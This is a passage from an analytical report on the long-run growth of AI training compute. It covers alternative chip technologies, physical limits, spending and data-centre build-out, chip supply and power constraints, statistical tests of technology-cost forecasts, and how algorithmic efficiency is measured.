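The second chip costs far more than the electricity it would save. An H100 costs about $30,000 and uses about $1,500 of electricity in three years, so a buyer would spend another $30,000 to save $750. Chips would have to become about 40 times cheaper relative to electricity before the second chip paid for itself. Reversible computing therefore makes most sense if hardware becomes cheap and energy becomes the main cost.

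The technology is at an early stage. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that Vaire's test chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy in August 2025 than an ordinary chip doing the same computation. According to eeNews Europe, Vaire made its first chip with simple, unoptimized logic on an old 22 nm process. Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune that the company expects to halve the electricity used for many computations, but nobody had independently verified this.

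Superconducting circuits carry current without resistance, but they need extreme cold. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, October 2026) describes a memory bit that runs at -269°C and uses an estimated 2 × 10^-22 joules, about five times Landauer's bound at that temperature. Even an ideal refrigerator uses about 70 joules of work to remove one joule of heat at that temperature and release it at room temperature. Including that work, the bit uses 1.4 × 10^-20 joules, which is five times Landauer's bound at room temperature. Cooling therefore cannot get a computer below the room-temperature bound, and real refrigerators need several times more energy than ideal ones. The bit would still use far less energy than an ordinary transistor, but it is only a single memory bit, far simpler than a processor. Markov (2014) noted that earlier superconducting circuits used reversible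 logic to go below Landauer's bound but apparently failed to scale up.

**Optical computing** uses light, which can carry data a long way without charging a wire. Its clearest use is moving data between chips, and in 2025 NVIDIA announced network switches with optical components built into the package. Doing arithmetic with light is less advanced. In 2025 the company Lightmatter described a processor that performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts. That is roughly 8 × 10^11 operations per joule, a little more than half the rated efficiency of an H100.

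**Analogue computing** represents numbers as continuous quantities such as voltage or charge. A circuit can multiply by letting a voltage drive current through a resistance, and add by joining wires so that the currents combine. A few movements of charge replace the thousands of switching events in a digital multiplication. Neural networks tolerate small errors, so such circuits might even use less energy than the 100 kT minimum for reliable logic.

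Mamaluy and colleagues set a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation for hardware of this kind and think digital chips cannot reach it through better transistors alone. Ho and colleagues' ceiling is equivalent to 3.4 femtojoules for a 16-bit digital operation, well inside that range. The two groups therefore disagree about how much analogue computing could add, and the answer depends largely on whether digital chips can run at very low voltages.

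Analogue designs must also keep their signals accurate across millions of imperfect parts, and the most ambitious recent results come from simulations. Live Science's *MIT designs computing component that uses waste heat* describes silicon structures that multiply matrices by guiding heat, with more than 99% accuracy in simulation, but a large language model would need millions of them. Researchers at MIT and Extropic, a chip startup, simulated a computer that uses thermal noise to generate random samples. They claim up to 10,000 times better energy efficiency on some AI tasks, but a commercial chip seems years away, according to IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026).

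**Quantum computers** offer large speedups on particular problems, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules. Markov points out that they are no faster at sorting and many other everyday tasks, so adding their speed to a FLOP/s curve would be misleading. Their basic units, qubits, are fragile, and protecting each one from errors takes many others. In 2025, IBM planned to build a machine by 2029 that can run 100 million operations on 200 error-corrected qubits. An H100 performs that many operations in a ten-millionth of a second. The two kinds of operation are not equivalent, but a quantum computer must solve a problem in vastly fewer steps to make up for that difference.

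### Lloyd's ultimate limits

Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, set aside all particular technologies and asked what one kilogram of matter in one litre could compute. Quantum mechanics limits how fast a system with average energy E can move from one distinguishable state to another, and this allows at most

2E / πħ

operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. If all the mass of the computer becomes usable energy (E = mc²), the limit is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. The maximum entropy of the same litre limits its memory to about 10^31 bits.

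Such a computer would be a plasma at more than 500 million degrees. Correcting its errors could require 4 × 10^26 watts, about the Sun's output. Lloyd also considered ordinary matter, with one bit stored on each atomic nucleus. A kilogram contains about 10^25 nuclei, and each bit could change about 10^15 times a second, for a total of 10^40 operations per second. He did not guarantee that anyone will ever reach these limits.

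An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, and Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is about 10^25 times higher. If speed doubled every two years, closing that gap would take about 166 years. Lloyd's operations are much simpler than a FLOP, but correcting for that would change the date by only a few decades. The ultimate limits therefore rule out almost nothing before 2100, and Markov calls them too loose to constrain practical computers.

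These calculations give only a maximum, and every date in this section comes from extending a past growth rate to that maximum. Progress can stop far below it. Heat caused processor clocks to level off at a few billion cycles a second, more than 100,000 times below the rate at which Lloyd's nuclei could change state. Engineers can also get past a limit when its assumptions no longer hold. The usual formula for optical resolution suggested that light with a wavelength of 193 nm could not print features of 65 nm. Chipmakers used that light down to the 14 nm generation by changing the masks and the lighting, and later by exposing each layer several times.

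## Spending, electric power and chip supply

The training compute of the largest AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year, while computing per dollar has grown only 40% to 50% a year. Developers have made up the difference by buying more chips and running them for longer. How long they can keep doing this depends mainly on money, electricity and chip factories.

### Where the growth came from

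Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010 and attributes most of that growth to higher spending. For the largest language models, it estimates fivefold growth a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six.

Epoch AI split the growth into its sources by fitting a separate trend to each factor, using the models that ranked among the ten largest since 2018. The last column converts the rates into shares of the total growth, counted in doublings.

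| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |

The three growth rates multiply to 3.6-fold a year, less than the 4.2-fold growth in training compute for the same group, because developers did not disclose every factor for every model. For models with all three factors on record, the product grew 4.3-fold a year.

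Hardware costs support the same conclusion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) studied 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest for AI when they opened between 2019 and early 2025. Their speed grew 2.5-fold a year, as the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6-fold. Their inflation-adjusted cost grew 1.9-fold a year, so higher spending accounts for about 70% of the growth in speed. The costs are mostly estimates, and the dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but the gap between the growth rates of speed and cost is large enough to remain despite considerable error.

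Longer training runs will soon stop adding to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI expects training runs for the largest language models to reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. A developer planning a longer run would usually do better to start later with newer chips and methods. With only the other two factors, training compute would grow 2.4-fold a year, unless developers bought chips even faster than before.

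### Spending and data centres in 2026

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the year's AI capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion. Some of that pays for leases and power contracts that add capacity only later. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI capital spending by all companies is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. According to *The finances of AI*, Epoch AI projected in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Further growth at the same pace would then require borrowing, new share issues or much higher revenue.

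The companies that develop the leading models mostly rent their computing power. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

Epoch AI also tracks the largest data centres and measures their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match their speed. The table lists some of the record holders and the largest site planned for early 2028.

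| Date | Site | Owner | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,500,000 |
| January 2028 (planned) | Hyperion | Meta | 3,700,000 |

The record doubled about every seven months up to November 2026. The plan for Hyperion implies a doubling in about eleven months, and a site not yet under construction is unlikely to beat it, since Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. Even so, the industry is ahead of the older trend, which Pilz and colleagues extrapolated to 500,000 H100-equivalents for June 2026. Meta's Prometheus site had reached 760,000 by the end of May. The largest sites now draw almost a gigawatt, which is roughly the output of one nuclear reactor.

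Published training runs lag well behind this capacity. The largest that Epoch AI knows of is xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 25 times as much compute as GPT-4. The two models came out 28 months apart, which implies fourfold growth a year. Colossus 2, running at 40% of its peak speed for three and a half months, could perform about 5.5 × 10^27 FLOP, eleven times the Grok 4 total. A developer may already have trained a model on that scale, but Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, so the fivefold trend is hard to confirm for the past year and a half.

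### Nesov's slowdown argument

Vladimir Nesov, in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), asked what happens to training compute when budgets stop growing. He started with GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022 on roughly 24,000 A100 chips with a combined peak speed of 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The data centre that OpenAI's partners were building in Abilene, Texas, would reach about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP/s in 2026, an increase of about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

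Most of the gain came from higher spending. Nesov estimated that a leading system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 and that Abilene would cost $22 billion to $28 billion, an increase of 2.35-fold a year. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he called "borderline plausible", and $770 billion in 2030. He thought nobody would pay the 2030 price unless AI had become far more capable by then.

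If budgets level off in 2028, compute can grow only as fast as price-performance, for which Nesov used 1.4-fold a year. The arithmetic is then short:

2022 to 2028: 3.55^6 ≈ 2,000

after 2028: 1.4^22.6 ≈ 2,000

Repeating six years of growth would take almost 23 years, until about 2050. Nesov's projection is conditional on AI having no transformative commercial success, and he did not particularly expect that condition to hold.

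Nesov's forecast of capacity has held up well so far. Epoch AI expected Abilene to reach 1.0 million H100-equivalents in November 2026, close to his 1.1 million. But his cost estimates look too low. *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, which implies about $45 billion for the 1.2 gigawatts planned at Abilene. In the comments on his article, Nesov later put a five-gigawatt system for 2028 at $200 billion, including buildings and power equipment.

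But companies are spending more than Nesov assumed. He wrote that a large cloud company could afford about $80 billion of capital spending a year. If five companies share the $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, they average $140 billion each. A $200 billion system that lasts four years costs $50 billion a year before interest and profit, the same amount OpenAI planned to spend on all its computing in 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) also concludes, from Anthropic's building plans, that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The money for an on-trend system in 2028 therefore seems to be available. Construction is further behind, since Nesov's 2028 system would equal 15 million H100s, four times the capacity planned for Hyperion. A developer would have to combine several sites or accept a delay.

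A higher spending limit would delay the slowdown but not make it less severe. If budgets kept growing until 2030, compute would have risen about 25,000-fold since 2022. With growth of 1.4-fold a year after that, another 25,000-fold rise would take 30 years.

### The reply from chip supply

One commenter on Nesov's article preferred to start from factories. On this approach, the compute available for one training run is the product of four things:

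speed per area of silicon × area of AI chips produced × share used in the run × length of the run

For the next three years, the commenter expected speed per area to grow 1.35-fold a year, production 1.65-fold and the share 1.5-fold, or about 3.4-fold combined, close to Nesov's 3.55. But the share cannot exceed 100%, and production has grown quickly partly because AI chips used only 5% to 10% of TSMC's most advanced capacity and could take more of it from other products. After those three years, the commenter's central guess was 1.3-fold annual growth in production and 1.2-fold in hardware, or 1.56-fold combined.

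Nesov moved some way towards this figure. He noted that the largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19 billion to $26 billion in today's money, and that 25 years later the biggest technology companies could spend three to four times as much each year. Similar growth after an AI bust would add about 10% a year to budgets, and 1.1 × 1.4 is also about 1.55. The second 2,000-fold gain would then arrive around 2045.

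The two methods agree, but the supply figure generously assumes that the output of AI silicon will grow 1.3-fold a year from 2028 to 2045, or about 86-fold in total. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's wafer capacity grew 8% a year from 2014 to 2023. At that rate, output would grow less than fourfold in the 17 years to 2045. The commenter admitted that 1.3 might be too high. The table shows how much the date depends on such assumptions.

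| Assumption after 2028 | Growth per year | Date of the next 2,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Production 1.3×, hardware 1.2× | 1.56× | 2045 |
| Flat budgets, Epoch AI's recent price-performance trend | 1.49× | 2047 |
| Flat budgets, Nesov's price-performance trend | 1.40× | 2050–51 |
| Production 1.08×, hardware 1.2× | 1.30× | 2057 |
| Flat budgets, price-performance doubling every 4.1 years | 1.18× | 2073 |

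Leading developers already use a rising share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and exceed 80% in five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the whole industry's. Sustaining fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year from about $1 trillion, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

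### Physical limits to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether anything other than money would stop training compute from growing fourfold a year until 2030. At that rate, the largest training run would reach about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
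| Power across US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents for training | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s, which drew about 27 megawatts including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected a fourfold gain in chip efficiency, a twofold gain from 8-bit numbers and a threefold increase in training time, so the run would need about 200 times as much power, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

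The study assumed that US data centre capacity would grow from 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030 and that non-AI uses would take 60 gigawatts of it. A single developer might get a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and devote 80% of that, or 8 gigawatts, to training. Since few sites could provide that much power, developers would probably have to spread a training run across several regions.

Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited the supply of chips. Epoch AI expected the output of AI processors to grow 30% to 100% a year, and its median estimate was that 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for one developer's training by 2030.

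Latency limits the size of a training run. Training updates a model's weights after each batch of text, and the updates must happen one after another. Each update takes at least as long as signals need to pass through the model's layers and between chips, so only a limited number fit into a run of several months. Larger batches reduce the number of updates needed, but beyond a certain size they bring little further benefit.

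Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chips. In 2025, Pilz and colleagues estimated a higher power requirement. They extrapolated that the leading system in 2030 would use two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power. They also considered power the main obstacle.

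Supply has since grown faster than the 2024 study assumed. OpenAI's data centre capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, rising from 0.2 gigawatts to 1.9, and the company forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. That would exceed the 8 gigawatts in the study's central case three years early, although OpenAI also needs the power to serve its users. Chip sales are on course as well. Buyers had acquired about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, cumulative sales would reach nearly 900 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. A developer with a fifth of them would have more than 100 million for training.

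Data could be scarcer than the study's range suggests. Many current models activate only a small part of their weights for each token, which saves compute but requires more text. Nesov calculated that a model of this kind trained with 5 × 10^28 FLOP would ideally need 1,400 trillion tokens. Developers might have 100 trillion tokens of usable text, so they would have to train on it 14 times. Repetition helps much less after about the fifth time.

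### Longer lead times

Larger projects also take longer to plan and build. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that investors will not commit a trillion dollars at once because the returns are too uncertain. Instead, they will fund roughly a tenfold increase and wait for the resulting products to earn money before deciding on the next, and this wait gets longer at each step.

A developer can rent up to about $30 million of computing almost immediately and buy up to $1 billion of chips in about six months. A $3 billion data centre takes one to two years, and a site costing $10 billion to $30 billion, with its own power plant, takes two to three. At around $300 billion, the industry would need new chip factories, which take four to five years. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in spending adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing in 2025 and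 was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay that to about 2035.

This may have happened before. Epoch AI has suggested that growth in the largest training runs slowed past about 10^22 FLOP because developers then needed large dedicated clusters, though it is not confident in the explanation. But builders can sometimes move much faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. Epoch AI also allows that each tenfold increase might add only four months.

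Spending in 2026 does not show the predicted slowdown. OpenAI's spending was on course to triple and Anthropic's was growing fourfold a year, both faster than the argument's 2.2-fold rate. These companies rent much of their capacity from firms that had already ordered the chips, so they have not yet had to wait for new factories. The argument will matter more once they have used up that supply.

### Spending as a fixed share of output

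Over several decades, spending on computing cannot keep growing faster than the economy that pays for it. Let s be the share of world output spent on AI computing, Y world output after inflation, and P the computing that a dollar buys. Then

compute bought per year = s × Y × P

If s stays constant, Y grows at a rate g and P at a rate p, compute grows each year by a factor of

(1 + g) × (1 + p)

If spending can grow only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, and price-performance improves by 40% a year, the computing power that can be bought grows 1.44-fold a year (1.03 × 1.40). Cotra's forecast also uses this kind of limit for spending on the largest training run.

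The 2026 figures show what a share of 1% buys. A trillion dollars pays for about 26 one-gigawatt data centres at $38 billion each. At Colossus 2's ratio of roughly 1.5 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, they would hold about 40 million. Running for a year at a third of their peak speed, these would perform

4 × 10^7 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 1/3 × 3.15 × 10^7 s ≈ 4 × 10^29 FLOP

This is about 800 times the training compute of Grok 4. No single run would get all of it, because several developers share the chips and use many of them to serve customers.

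The next table keeps the share at 1% and economic growth at 3%, and applies the three doubling times for price-performance from the start of the report.

| Price-performance doubles every | Growth in compute per year | FLOP per year in 2050 | FLOP per year in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 years | 22% | 5 × 10^31 | 10^36 |
| 2.5 years | 36% | 6 × 10^32 | 3 × 10^39 |
| 1.7 years | 55% | 1.5 × 10^34 | 5 × 10^43 |

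Economic growth contributes only a factor of two by 2050 and nine by 2100, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from price-performance. By 2100, even the row with the slowest growth is ten times Ho and colleagues' energy-based ceiling of 10^35 FLOP for conventional chips. The rule can therefore describe the budget for 2100, but price-performance would have to grow more slowly or improve through another kind of hardware.

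Electricity could become a problem much earlier. The cost and power demand of leading AI supercomputers have grown at nearly the same rate, so the power needed per dollar of hardware has stayed roughly constant. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI instead assumed that computing per dollar would double every two years and energy efficiency every three. A dollar of chips would then need twice as much power every six years, and 16 times as much by 2050. Power plants and grid connections would take a growing share of the budget, leaving less for chips.

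Spending a rising share of economic output on computing would also speed up growth in compute, but only for a time. Going from 1% to 10% would multiply compute by ten, equal to about seven years of growth at 1.4-fold a year. The *GATE* model puts the optimal investment in AI today at $25 trillion, a prediction that Epoch AI itself calls dubious. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. The share could just as well fall. Nesov expects that if AI disappoints, spending would crash in the early 2030s and then grow again from a lower level.

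Explosive economic growth, perhaps driven by AI, would raise world output (Y) much faster than 3% a year. If output grew 30% a year, compute would grow 1.82-fold a year with the same gains in price-performance. To sustain 3.55-fold growth in compute with spending at a constant share of output, output would have to grow about 2.5-fold every year.

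## Statistical tests of long-range technology forecasts

Most of the spread in projections of future compute comes from the assumed growth rate of price-performance, so it matters how well such trends have held in the past. Researchers test this by hindcasting. They fit a trend using only the data available by some past year, extend it, and compare the result with what happened.

### Moore's law against Wright's law

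In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled. This relationship is now called Wright's law, or the experience curve. Moore's law, in the general form that forecasters use, makes cost depend on time alone:

Moore: cost = B × e^(−at)

Wright: cost = B × x^(−w)

Here t is time, x is cumulative production, and B, a and w are constants fitted to each technology. Moore's law implies that costs fall steadily over time however much producers make, while Wright's law implies that costs fall only as fast as producers gain experience through cumulative production.

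*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four others on 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy sources, transistors and DRAM, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A formula combining the two fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that the researchers dropped it. The choice of law mattered little, since errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

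Long-range forecasts of technology costs can have large errors. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error of a factor of two either way. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with an expected error of about a factor of five.

Devendra Sahal had explained in 1979 why the two laws are hard to tell apart. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, then x is proportional to e^(gt), and Wright's law becomes

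cost ∝ e^(−wgt)

which is Moore's law with a = wg. Nagy and colleagues found that production of almost every technology had grown roughly exponentially, and that the measured values of w were close to a/g.

In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) repeated the comparison with 51 technologies. They tested Wright's law with the true figures for future production, which no real forecaster has, and it still did only slightly better. Cumulative production adds up all earlier years, so one good or bad year barely changes its growth. Both studies rely largely on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent tests would be.

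Extrapolation seems to be more accurate than expert judgment, at least for energy. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites a 2021 study by Meng and colleagues in which experience curves predicted energy costs better than experts did.

### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the error of a Moore's law forecast should be. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

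y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K, the technology's volatility. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a shortage raises the price this year, the forecast for every later year rises too. With a fitted trend line, the price would be expected to return to its old path.

A forecaster estimates μ by averaging the last m yearly changes, then extends it τ years ahead. The shocks still to come add K²τ to the variance of the forecast error. The estimate of μ is also slightly wrong, because an average of m noisy changes has a variance of K²/m. That mistake repeats every year, so after τ years it is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large. Together:

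variance of log error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon τ equals the record length m. Beyond that point, most of the error comes from not knowing the growth rate precisely.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They started from every possible year, used only six years of data for each forecast, and looked up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice as large as predicted. To match the observed errors, they let 63% of each year's shock carry over into the next. The average carry-over estimated from the individual series was only about 25%, so the higher figure may also compensate for other faults in the model, such as drifts that changed.

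GPU price records cover about 20 years, so m = 20 is reasonable for AI chips. The table applies the formula to forecasts starting in 2026, with K = 0.24, the volatility Farmer and Lafond measured for transistor costs. A typical error is one standard deviation, converted from a logarithm into a factor.

| | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Years ahead (τ) | 24 | 74 |
| Error from estimated drift (τ²/m) | 28.8 | 273.8 |
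| Square root of τ + τ²/m | 7.3 | 18.6 |
| Typical error | 5.7-fold | 88-fold |
| Typical error with 63% carry-over | 11-fold | 440-fold |
| 95% range with 63% carry-over | 100-fold either way | 150,000-fold either way |

The error for 2100 is 2.6 times the error for 2050 on a log scale, but the difference is far larger when the errors are expressed as factors. Most of the error comes from uncertainty about the drift, or growth rate. If forecasters knew the growth rate exactly, the typical errors without carry-over would be about 3-fold for 2050 and 8-fold for 2100. With five years of data instead of 20, they would be 17-fold and 3,700-fold.

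Transistor volatility is a fair proxy for AI chip volatility. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also more volatile, and their fitted lines give a volatility (K) of 0.23 to 0.28 for a technology improving by 40% a year. DRAM was more volatile than transistors, with a K of 0.38.

If computing per dollar grows 40% a year, it will rise about 3,200-fold by 2050. With carry-over, the typical range around that forecast is 300-fold to 34,000-fold, and the 95% range is about 30-fold to 330,000-fold. Chip roadmaps and shorter number formats could provide a 20-fold to 45-fold gain, which is around the bottom of the 95% range. Under this model, then, it is very unlikely that engineers will achieve everything on their current roadmaps and nothing else. But extending a fitted trend means assuming that unplanned inventions will keep arriving at the old rate, while roadmaps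 leave them out, so the actual gain is probably somewhere between the two.

No hindcast has tested a forecast as long as the one to 2100. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the only series that allows a test more than 34 years ahead is for milk production in the United States, and it stops at 73. They also found some evidence that progress more than 11 years ahead came slightly slower than forecast. Projections of AI compute have recently erred the other way, according to a review described in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

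### Trends that stopped

The formula can fail badly, as it does for processor clock speed. Clock speed grew about 37% a year between 1981 and 2000, and extending that trend gives about 7,300 GHz for 2026. Even if today's figure is 5 GHz, the forecast is about 1,500 times too high, because the trend stopped when Dennard scaling ended.

For a forecast of that length, with the transistor volatility and 63% carry-over, the formula gives a typical error of about 13-fold. A 1,500-fold error is nearly three standard deviations and should happen less than 1% of the time. The formula assumes that growth in each future year comes from the same distribution as past growth, but growth in clock speed fell to almost nothing and stayed there.

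Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends can break. Their data contain several examples, so the errors they measured already include some of the effect of such breaks. They also mention coal power plants, whose construction costs fell until about 1980 and then rose. A break can also speed up progress. *From Sputnik to Starship* reports that since about 2010, the cost of space launches has fallen more with each doubling of cumulative payload than it did before.

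Market data may give little warning of bursts of technological improvement. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) used records of 1.74 million electronic components to track the best performance available. In the 29 measures they studied most closely, 78% of the episodes of large improvement lasted a single year. They also tried to forecast advances in 204 measures, and adding data on product range and competition between manufacturers did not improve the forecasts. If AI chips also improve in bursts, a growth rate measured over three years depends heavily on whether the period includes a burst.

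The tests also over-represent technologies that succeeded. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year in their data. A forecaster at the start of those records could not have known which ones to drop. Lafond and colleagues warn of a strong bias in their sample because it comes from published studies of experience curves. Technologies that companies soon abandoned seldom have ten years of price data.

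The thing being measured also changes. Nagy and colleagues point out that a transistor on a modern chip may perform very differently from an early one sold separately, though the data count both as one unit. AI chips raise the same problem because their operations vary in numerical precision. Forecasters can also change the measure they use. Clock speed stopped improving a few years after 2000, but computing per dollar continued to improve. If forecasters keep switching to whichever measure is still growing, trends will look more durable than they are.

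The random walk has no upper limit either. By 2100, growth of 40% a year would multiply computing per dollar by about 65 billion, and even the bottom of the 95% range is a gain of about 420,000-fold. For conventional chips working with 16-bit numbers, the cost of electricity alone limits the gain to about 10,000-fold, so physical limits constrain a forecast for 2100 more than the error formula does.

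Forecasters who expect a limit often use an S-curve, which *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, found to be the most common type of growth curve. One version is the logistic curve:

performance = L / (1 + a × e^(−bt))

Growth is almost exponential at first and slows as performance approaches the limit L. L is hard to estimate because data from before the slowdown fit a wide range of limits about equally well. Forecasters can instead derive L from physics, but estimates of the limit on the energy efficiency of conventional chips still differ by more than a factor of ten.

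### When AI chip output surges or stalls

Moore's and Wright's laws give similar forecasts only while production grows at a steady rate. AI chip production may not grow steadily, because it depends on budgets that have been growing much faster than the economy.

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough comparison. The total computing power of AI chips sold has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and computing per dollar 1.49-fold. Sahal's formula then gives

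w = ln 1.49 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 0.44

so each doubling of cumulative output would raise computing per dollar by about 35%. This value rests on only three years of data and treats the whole gain as a result of experience. The table shows what each law predicts after ten years. The last column assumes that half of the usual progress comes from experience and half from the passage of time.

| Output of AI computing power | Moore's law | Wright's law | Half of each |
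|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 54-fold | 54-fold | 54-fold |
| Surge: cumulative output grows 4-fold a year | 54-fold | 420-fold | 150-fold |
| Stall: yearly output stays at its present level | 54-fold | 2.3-fold | 11-fold |

The stall has such a large effect because output has been growing so fast that all the chips sold so far equal only about 1.7 years of sales at the current rate. Ten more years at that rate would raise the cumulative total sevenfold, which is less than three doublings. The result is not very sensitive to w. With the value Lafond and colleagues found for transistors, 0.85, the gain would still be only about fivefold.

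If spending stayed flat instead of output, buyers would get more computing each year as chips improved, but under Wright's law price-performance would still rise only about fourfold over the decade. Nesov's slowdown projection follows Moore's law in assuming that price-performance keeps growing at a fixed rate. If Wright's law is closer to the truth, a long freeze in spending would slow the growth of compute considerably more than he projected.

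The assumption that experience and time each account for half of the fall in costs comes from American military production in the Second World War. According to INET Oxford, a research institute at the University of Oxford, the two effects can be separated in this period because demand came mainly from the war, not from falling prices, and production first rose and then fell. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) found that the two contributed roughly equally. Weapons and ships of the 1940s differ greatly from AI chips, but peacetime data rarely allow such a test. Nagy and colleagues, for example, had too few cases in which production departed from exponential growth to tell the laws apart.

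A surge also makes forecasts from Wright's law less precise, because any error in the estimate of w is multiplied by the future growth in the logarithm of experience. In the surge above, that growth is about 1.5 times as fast as in the past, so the variance from this error is about 2.3 times as large.

It is also unclear which production should count as experience. *The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, notes that forecasts depend on whether different versions of a technology learn from one another. AI chips come from the same factories as processors for phones and ordinary computers, so manufacturers would keep gaining experience in making transistors even if AI orders stalled. Experience in designing tensor cores or assembling high-bandwidth memory comes mostly from AI chips, so it would accumulate much more slowly.

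## Measuring algorithmic progress and combining it with hardware growth

By most estimates, algorithmic efficiency has grown faster than computing per dollar, so it affects projections of effective compute even more. If efficiency tripled every year from 2026 to 2050, it would multiply effective compute by about 300 billion, compared with 3,200 for computing per dollar growing at 40% a year.

### Holding performance fixed

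Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown used the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current interest in neural networks. They retrained later networks on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, until each one matched that accuracy. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and half as many operations per pass.

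Small choices affect such a result. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a later ImageNet estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu, in which the compute needed halved every 9 months (95% interval 4 to 25 months). Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* starts from that estimate and adjusts it by a separate factor, because progress towards transformative AI may be faster or slower than progress in image recognition.

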